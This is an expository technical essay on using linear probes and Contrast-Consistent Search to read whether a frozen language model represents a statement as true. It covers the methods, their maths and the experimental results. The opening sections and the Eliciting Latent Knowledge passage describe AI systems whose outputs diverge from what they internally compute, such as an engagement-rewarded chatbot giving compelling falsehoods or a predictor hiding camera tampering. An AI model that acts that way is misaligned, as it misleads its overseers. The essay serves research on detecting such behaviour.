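# Supervised linear probes and Contrast-Consistent Search as readouts of truth in frozen language models

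## What a probe reads from a frozen model

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and scores some property of what the network is processing. The network is frozen, so its weights, the numbers set during its own training, do not change while researchers fit the probe. Researchers have been particularly interested in using probes on language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text, to try to tell whether a statement is true. One kind of probe, the supervised linear probe, learns from statements that people have labeled true or false. Another, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), needs no such labels because it uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

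Researchers probe a model's internal state because it can carry the right answer even when the output is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CCS, attributes this mismatch to what training rewards. A model trained to imitate human text learns common misconceptions too. A chatbot rewarded for engagement may produce compelling but false text. If people rate the answers, training rewards errors they cannot detect as much as correct answers. Burns and colleagues doubt that larger models alone would solve this, since the problem lies in the training objective rather than the model's capability. More careful labelling can help only on some questions, because nobody can write labels for questions that go beyond what people know.

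### Activations and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of computation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps within each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector at the last layer. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

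An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. An eight-token sentence therefore produces 256 activations, or about a million numbers, and a probe typically takes just one of those activations as input.

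A probe reads the activation at a chosen token position and layer. The position is easier to choose. Attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final token's activation can reflect the whole statement, and both Poulis and colleagues and Burns and colleagues use it. The layer is harder to choose. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and found that the truth of simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France.") becomes almost perfectly separable in the early to middle layers, while the correctness of arithmetic becomes separable much later. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, although the middle layers worked better for two of their six models.

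A direction is also a vector of 4,096 numbers. Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single number, the score. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with activations of only two numbers, so that each statement is a dot on a sheet of paper. If the true statements sit mostly on one side and the false ones on the other, an arrow from the false cluster to the true cluster is a direction, and a dot's position along the arrow is its score. For example, with the direction (2, 1), an activation of (0.5, 1) scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, and an activation of (−1, 0) scores −2.

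Many probes then turn the score into a probability. The version that Poulis and colleagues use is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is the direction. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1: a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Subtracting μ (mean-centring) puts the zero point in the middle of the data. Fitting the probe means choosing w, and in this version there is nothing else to choose.

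The probe has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while the model has nearly eight billion. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the probe never receives the text, and compare its task to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. If such a simple device can separate new true statements from new false ones, the model's layers must already have mostly separated them, or at least computed something that correlates with truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks to predict what a picture showed. For truth in language models, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical result by Bürger and colleagues, who reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous true and false statements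 using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some intermediate processing.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements for which the probe's label matches the reference answer. The probe labels a statement true if the probability it assigns is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and false if it is below. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements. If nine in ten statements are true, a probe that always returns "true" gets 90%, which is why researchers usually balance their data.

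AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements get 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. The accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 50%, since the probe misclassifies the statements scored 0.4 and 0.6. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks false statements above true ones.

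The difference between accuracy and AUROC matters when a probe moves to a new kind of text. All the scores may shift up or down together, so the old threshold no longer works even though the ranking is unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain statements kept its direction when the same kind of statement came in a chat format, and only the offset changed. The probe's accuracy would have dropped at the old threshold, but a new threshold fixes this. Getting a yes or no from the probe still requires a threshold, which a high AUROC does not provide.

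### Latent knowledge, and three things a probe might track

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the general problem, often shortened to ELK, of extracting information that people need from an AI system that already contains it. In its example, an AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their video looks just as good. The predictor could hardly get that video right without in some sense computing the tampering, so the information people need is inside the system.

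Their first proposal is to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions from the predictor's internal computation, on scenes so simple that people are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters can answer every training question correctly. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own representation of the scene into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give different answers only on scenes that fool people, which is where the reporter is needed. When people mislabel a training scene, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, so it scores better in training than the direct translator.

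A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and there is the same ambiguity about what it tracks. It might track the reference answer, as given by a reliable answer key. It might track what a labeller would say, including the labeller's errors. Or it might track what the model represents about the statement, which can differ from both because the model may have learned a falsehood that no answer key contains and no labeller would endorse.

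Suppose the reference answers, the labellers' judgements and the model's own representation agree on 980 of 1,000 questions. A probe that perfectly copies either the labellers or the model's representation will then score at least 98% against the reference answers. An accuracy of 98% therefore doesn't show which of the three the probe tracks, and only the other 20 questions could provide evidence. A training set of easy, uncontroversial facts may contain no such questions. Adding more easy facts to the test would make the accuracy estimate more precise but wouldn't help determine what the probe tracks.

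There are more than three candidates for what a probe reads. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, note that a probe trained on examples where the model answers correctly may learn to find either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, and that the training data can't be used to tell which. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, worry that a probe may find the views of a character the model is simulating. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* adds that a truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

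Most experiments define what counts as truth. Poulis and colleagues, for example, define it as agreement with the reference label, which at least makes the results checkable. Herrmann and Levinstein require more before they would say a probe has found anything like a belief. Their four requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use means that the model must draw on the representation in working out what to write. Accuracy does not guarantee this, because a probe could score well on a pattern that plays no part in the output.

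### The contrast pair

CCS needs contrast pairs, which are usually made by taking a question with two mutually exclusive answers and completing it once with each. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" gives the texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other is false, but the researcher does not need to know which. The answers can also be words other than "Yes" and "No". For a film review, Burns and colleagues ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative and append each word in turn.

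The model processes the two texts separately, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, which is the difference the researcher wants to find. They also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and this difference tends to dominate because the activation comes from that token. A probe that detected only the word would give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. Its answers would be confident and opposite within each pair, so they would satisfy the CCS objective without carrying any information about cats.

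The remedy is to centre the two groups separately. The researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts, giving μ⁺, and those of all the "No" texts, giving μ⁻, and subtracts from each activation the mean of its own group:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻.

In a toy example with two questions, the first number in each activation reflects the answer word and the second reflects truth.

| Text | True? | Activation | After centring |
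|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | Yes | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | No | (−10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | No | (10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | Yes | (−10, 1) | (0, 1) |

The mean of the "Yes" texts is (10, 0) and the mean of the "No" texts is (−10, 0). Subtracting each group's mean from that group's activations sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting a single mean from all four activations would change nothing, because that mean is (0, 0). In a real model, the word and the truth value are not stored in separate numbers, but the subtraction applies to all 4,096 numbers at once, so it doesn't require knowing where the word is encoded. The result does depend on the mix of questions. Here half of the "Yes" texts are true, but if they were mostly true or mostly false, the group means would also contain information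 about truth, and subtracting them would remove some of it.

The details vary between papers. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but consider this step less essential. Farquhar and colleagues divide by each group's standard deviation, and say the procedure only partly removes the answer word. Mallen and colleagues use a separate tool, LEACE, to erase every trace of the word that a linear classifier could detect.

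### The model has to judge the statement

Centring and labels can only bring out a difference that exists in the activations. According to Burns and colleagues, this requires that the model can evaluate the statement and actually does so while processing the text. They concede that it is unclear exactly when these two conditions hold. Supervised probes depend on the same conditions. Labels identify which activations belong to true statements, but if the model did not distinguish true statements from false ones, there is either no direction to find or only one for something that happens to accompany truth in the training set.

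There is now some evidence on the second condition. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from standard datasets, then asked them whether the proposed answer was correct, and applied a labelled linear probe at several points along the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, before the request for a judgment appeared, 0.812 after the request, and 0.818 just before the model gave its verdict. AUROC rose in all fourteen combinations of model and dataset. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at an intermediate layer pushed the models towards the verdict "correct", whereas adding random directions had essentially no effect, which bears on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use.

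Evaluation seems to come in degrees. A value of 0.741 is well above chance, so much of the relevant information is present without any request, and the request adds to it. The request can also change where the information lies. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, their probe learned a direction almost at right angles to the one it learned from the bare statement, at least in the early and middle layers.

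The first condition, capability, is harder to check from a probe's results. When the same request preceded each sum, a probe at layer 25 reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on sums with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", even though it was trained and tested on the same kind of sum. The model may be unable to do such sums, or it may do them but represent the result in a form that no linear probe at the final token can read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the model's own answers, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

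## Fitting a linear probe with labels

If a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, researchers can look for that separation by training a classifier on labelled statements. In an early attempt, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used a nonlinear classifier. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units on a language model's activations. They always tested the network on a topic they had left out of training, and its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. The network had about 1.1 million weights and fewer than 6,000 training statements. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights, and it gives researchers a single direction that they can examine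 and add to activations.

A model may learn to separate true from false text linearly because this helps it predict what comes next when true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, and false ones next to false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data with this pattern. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false linearly, which then lowered its prediction error.

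### Three ways to choose the direction

All three standard methods start from n activations h₁, …, hₙ, each with a label y that is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

Logistic regression assigns each statement the probability p = σ(w · h + b) and looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum is a penalty for wrong predictions. A true statement that gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to it, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. No formula gives the best w, so a computer approximates it step by step.

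The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises long vectors. Without it, w may never converge. If there are fewer training statements than the 4,096 numbers in an activation, some w almost always separates the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels. Doubling that w makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so w keeps growing. Meanwhile, its direction tends towards the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest statements. Mallen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 in all their experiments.

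Difference in means needs no optimisation. With μ₁ as the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ as that of the false ones, the direction is

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The output is a score, and the threshold can go halfway between the scores of the two averages.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this direction for the variation within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which shows how much each of the 4,096 numbers varies among statements with the same truth value and how each pair of numbers varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which statements of the same class differ a lot. The resulting direction maximizes the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them.

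The table has almost 17 million entries, and it has no inverse when there are fewer statements than dimensions. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to its diagonal, which gives w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this formula to connect the difference in means with LDA. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w points almost exactly along the difference in means. When λ is small, the formula applies most of the LDA correction.

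Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds the LDA direction if both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. A very heavy L2 penalty instead moves logistic regression towards the difference in means, at least when the classes are balanced, because it keeps w close to zero, where the loss falls fastest in that direction. The three methods therefore differ mainly in how far they correct for variation unrelated to the label.

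### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two numbers and follow the rule

x = s(1, 0) + z(1, 1),

where s is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The number z stands for some nuisance, such as the statement's topic. It comes from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and is independent of s.

The nuisance averages out within each class, so the true statements have mean (1, 0) and the false ones have mean (−1, 0). The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). An activation's score along this direction is s + z. For a true statement, the score has the right sign when z is above −1, which happens 84% of the time. By symmetry, the rate is the same for false statements.

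The direction (1, −1) does better. Its score is (s + z) − z = s, so it is always right. Four statements show the difference:

| True? | z | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Yes | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 (wrong) | 1 |
| No | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1 |
| No | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 (wrong) | −1 |

Regularised LDA gives the direction (1 + λ, −1) here. When λ is close to zero, this is almost (1, −1). When λ = 1, it is (2, −1), which classifies 97.7% of statements correctly. Accuracy falls towards 84% as λ grows. Logistic regression with a negligible penalty and plenty of data also approaches (1, −1), because that direction has the widest margin.

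The second number in each activation is z, so on its own it contains no information about truth. The perfect classifier still gives it as much weight as the first number, because subtracting it cancels the noise. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same effect in brain imaging, where a linear decoder can put a large weight on a spot in the scan that contains no relevant information but shares its noise with spots that do. The weights of an accurate classifier are therefore a poor guide to where a property is represented.

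This matters when researchers use a direction to intervene. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it processes a text, to change its behaviour. In the example, turning a false statement into a true one requires changing s from −1 to 1, which means adding (2, 0). This moves the false statement at (−0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5), the activation of a true statement with the same z. Adding (1, −1) instead moves it to (0.5, −0.5), which is also the activation of a true statement, but with z reduced from 0.5 to −0.5. If z stands for the topic, the intervention has changed the topic too.

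*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes the two roles in general terms. One vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, and the other is the direction in which an activation must move for the model to treat the statement as having the opposite truth value. The two vectors coincide if the nuisance direction is perpendicular to the truth direction. For example, replacing z(1, 1) with z(0, 1) would make both vectors (1, 0).

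Drawing on earlier work in brain imaging, Sadeghi and Becker recover the difference in means from the LDA direction by multiplying that direction by the covariance matrix of all the activations. In the example, the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the LDA direction (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

This all assumes that z is independent of truth. If z averaged 0.5 among the true statements and −0.5 among the false ones, the difference in means would be (3, 1), which points partly along the nuisance direction. So although the difference in means is the best method for recovering how truth moves the activations, it depends heavily on a balanced dataset.

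In practice, the directions differ more in some cases than in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions from logistic regression and the difference in means for two traits, compassion and honesty, in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for three of the four pairings of model and trait. It was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

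### Single statements and contrast pairs

A supervised probe can read one statement at a time, as in the example, or both members of a contrast pair. In the second case the researcher joins the two centred activations end to end, and logistic regression sees a single vector of 8,192 numbers. Its score is

w⁺ · h̃⁺ + w⁻ · h̃⁻ + b,

and the label records whether "Yes" is the correct answer. The output is thus an answer to the question, not a verdict on one text.

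The pair helps because its two texts share most of their content. Suppose that in the example both texts have the same z and opposite values of s. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 2s(1, 0), with no z left. Even the difference-in-means probe then classifies every pair correctly, because the subtraction removes the noise that the single-statement probe had to cancel with its weights. Logistic regression can do this subtraction by making w⁻ the negative of w⁺, but it doesn't have to.

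Burns and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both fit logistic regression to such joined activations and treat the result as a ceiling for CCS, because it uses labels. This is a reasonable yardstick but not a strict upper bound, because Burns and colleagues had at most 600 training questions per dataset, and a probe with thousands of weights may overfit so few. Comparing CCS with a probe on single statements would be even less fair, because the activations differ too. Mallen and colleagues point out that their single-statement probes use activations from the last token of the prompt, while their contrast-pair probes use those from the answer token after it. A practical advantage of the single-statement probe is that it can score a text without anyone first rewriting it as a question with two opposite answers.

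### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that the model almost certainly knows whether they are true, so that a failure would point to a problem with the probe rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Most of their datasets use a fixed template. For "The city of [city] is in [country]", they used cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, excluding city-states and cities that share a name. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, because China has many large cities, statements ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a probe could have used the word itself to predict the label.

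Other sets contain Spanish words with right or wrong English translations, comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", negated versions of the city and translation statements, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". In the "and" statements, each part is true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so that half of the combined statements are true. Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on messier collections from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies.

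Another dataset, "likely", consists of text generated by a language model, ending in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. It contains no factual claims, so a probe trained on it learns to tell likely from unlikely text. A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting this likelihood instead, since the two are often correlated. For the city statements, the correlation between being true and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.85. For the negated ones it is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false.

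To decide which activations to read, they took two prompts that differed only in a city's name, which made the final statement true in one and false in the other. They copied activations from the true prompt into the model's run on the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying noticeably changed the verdict only at the city's name, the statement's final word, its full stop, and the last position in the prompt, where the verdict forms. Their probes read the activation over the full stop.

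### What happened under intervention

The interventions tested whether the probes' directions affect what the model writes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third without a label. While the model processed the third, they added the probe's direction to the activations if the statement was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true. An effect of 0 means the verdict did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. None of the probes in the results below were trained on translation statements.

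| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
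| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes classified the translation statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means had several times the effect of logistic regression when both were fit on city statements. This is consistent with the two-dimensional example. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most of this difference disappeared, and logistic regression sometimes had a slightly larger effect.

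The difference in means from the "likely" data also moved the smaller model's verdicts by 0.70 and 0.54, although that probe was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements. A large effect on these statements therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

The other problem is that the vectors they added differ in length. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement raises its probe's score to that of the average true statement. This rule always gives the difference in means the longest vector. In the two-dimensional example, that vector would be (2, 0), of length 2, compared with (1, −1), of length 1.4. The extra length may account for some of the gap.

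Sadeghi and Becker's experiment addresses this second problem by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. They used three newer models and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across truthfulness and a second concept, whether a review is positive, the best probes came from a moderate λ and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Even in this fairer comparison, the difference in means was better at steering towards true answers, and the best probe had just 21% to 64% of its effect. For positive reviews the best probe steered about as well, so the advantage of the difference in means doesn't extend to every concept.

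A direction can also classify well above chance without affecting the model's behaviour. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), adding the direction of a probe for a certain kind of reasoning error changed the model's error rate no more than adding random directions did. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly found that removing a direction from the activations had no effect, even though the direction clearly beat its chance baseline.

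### What high accuracy shows

A linear probe trained on few statements can fit almost any labels, so its accuracy is informative only on statements it was not trained on. Even then, it is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from the model and how much from the probe's own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the activations. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only recognise the word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real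 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units left its real-task accuracy at 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Stronger L2 regularisation and less training data could also raise selectivity. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably help.

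For truth probes, a comparable control could give every country a random label and apply it to all statements that mention that country. A probe that predicts these labels on new statements must have memorised countries. Giving each statement its own random label would not work, because every probe would score about 50% on new statements. The control has to match whatever the probe might memorise. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning help a model to recover the right answer. Activations from early positions in the chain help more often than those from late ones, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the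 other, so they used information beyond position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same tag in the control. This rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself, and questions the assumption that success with random labels must come from the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as a pass mark.

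A control task detects memorisation, but it doesn't detect when a probe reads some other property that the model computes, such as how likely a text is. Marks and Tegmark's datasets can expose such a probe. Probes they trained on likely and unlikely text did well on the plain translation statements, but scored below chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

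## Fitting a probe with Contrast-Consistent Search

The probes in the previous section all need labelled statements. CCS needs only the rule that exactly one text in each contrast pair is true. Burns and colleagues look for a direction along which a model's activations follow this rule, on the assumption that few properties of a text other than its truth would do so. The procedure has four steps:

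1. Make contrast pairs and centre their activations as in the first section, which gives h̃⁺ for the "Yes" text and h̃⁻ for the "No" text of each pair.
2. Turn each centred activation into a probability.
3. Adjust the probe to lower a loss that contains no labels.
4. For a new question, combine the two probabilities into one answer.

### The two terms of the loss

The probabilities in step 2 are

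p⁺ = σ(w · h̃⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w · h̃⁻ + b).

Both texts share the same w and b, whereas the supervised probe on joined activations has separate weights for each text. With activations of 4,096 numbers, CCS therefore has 4,097 numbers to fit. For each pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training minimises the average of this sum over all pairs. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one probability is 0. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as a second rule of logic, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false.

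Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 to "Are cats mammals? No". The probabilities sum to 1.1, which exceeds 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.3, so the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09. The total loss for the pair is 0.10.

Either term alone has a useless solution. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that gives every text a probability of 0 has no confidence loss. With both terms, always answering 0.5 costs 0.25 per pair and always answering 0 costs 1. The cheapest constant lies in between. A probe that always answers p costs

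(2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1,

which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. A probe with a higher loss than this satisfies the objective less well than one that ignores its input.

The toy example from the first section shows how the loss can find a direction without labels. After centring, the two texts about cats have the activations (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the two texts about the sum have (0, −1) and (0, 1). With w = (0, 2) and b = 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 for the first pair and 0.12 and 0.88 for the second. The loss for each pair is 0.12², or about 0.014. With w = (2, 0), every probability is 0.5 and the loss for each pair is 0.25. The loss is much lower when w uses the second number, which reflects truth. Doubling w to (0, 4) lowers the loss to 0.0003, and it keeps falling as w gets longer, so w has no best length here, as in logistic regression without a penalty.

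### From two probabilities to one answer

Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They can differ, because the loss only discourages inconsistency and doesn't forbid it. CCS takes their average,

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)],

and answers "Yes" if this is above 0.5. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the average is ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Since the sigmoid always rises, this happens exactly when

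w · (h̃⁺ − h̃⁻) > 0.

The offset b drops out, and the answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. The probe doesn't need to put true texts on one side of a boundary and false texts on the other. For example, it could give the two cat texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. These are inconsistent, because the texts contradict each other, but the answer would still be "Yes".

CCS probes often seem to reach high accuracy even when their answers are inconsistent. *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* (Roger, 2023) repeated the experiments with two of the original models and measured the loss on test questions, which Burns and colleagues had not reported. The loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The probes had overfitted their training pairs, and on new pairs they often rated both answers true or both false.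 They were still accurate because they usually gave the correct answer the higher probability.

A CCS output of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean 90% confidence, and Fry and colleagues suggest dropping the probability interpretation. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. They applied CCS to each half on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs but was only 52.3% accurate, while the decoder probe was 97.8% accurate. UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, which may explain the decoder probe's high accuracy, but not why the less accurate probe gave more confident outputs.

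### The downward bias and the symmetric loss

The confidence term looks only for probabilities near 0. A probability near 1 is equally confident, but it lowers the loss only indirectly, through the consistency term. This gives the loss a downward bias, which Farquhar and colleagues remove by changing the confidence term to

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)².

The new term is small if either probability is close to 0 or to 1. The table compares the two versions.

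| p⁺ | p⁻ | Original loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each probability in the second row is 1 minus the corresponding probability in the first. The two rows are equally confident and equally inconsistent, but the original loss is twice as high for the first. Always answering 0.6 also gives twice the loss of always answering 0.4. The symmetric version of the loss removes both differences.

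For a given w, a bias that only lowered all the probabilities would not change the answers, since they depend only on the difference between the two activations, but it could still affect which w the training finds. Schouten and Bloem use the symmetric version too. In an online comment, Burns agreed that the confidence term isn't quite what is wanted, and described CCS as more of a prototype than a method ready for practical use.

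### Training and restarts

Burns and colleagues start from a random w of length 1 and lower the loss with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They use a learning rate of 0.01 and go through the training data 1,000 times. They repeat this ten times from different starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels. They put each question in about nine different wordings and centre the activations separately for each one, so that the probe can't rely on differences in wording.

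By default, AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which has a similar effect to the L2 penalty in logistic regression. When Roger switched this off, the loss on test questions became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. He also warns that the code originally released with the method contains major bugs, and recommends corrected versions.

The restarts are necessary because the loss can have several low points, and the starting point determines which one the optimiser reaches. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 CCS probes per dataset on activations from Llama-2-7b, changing only the starting point. On Marks and Tegmark's city statements, all 30 were about 99% accurate. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, probes that read the activation at the answer word averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage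 points, so a single run on such a dataset is weak evidence of what CCS can do.

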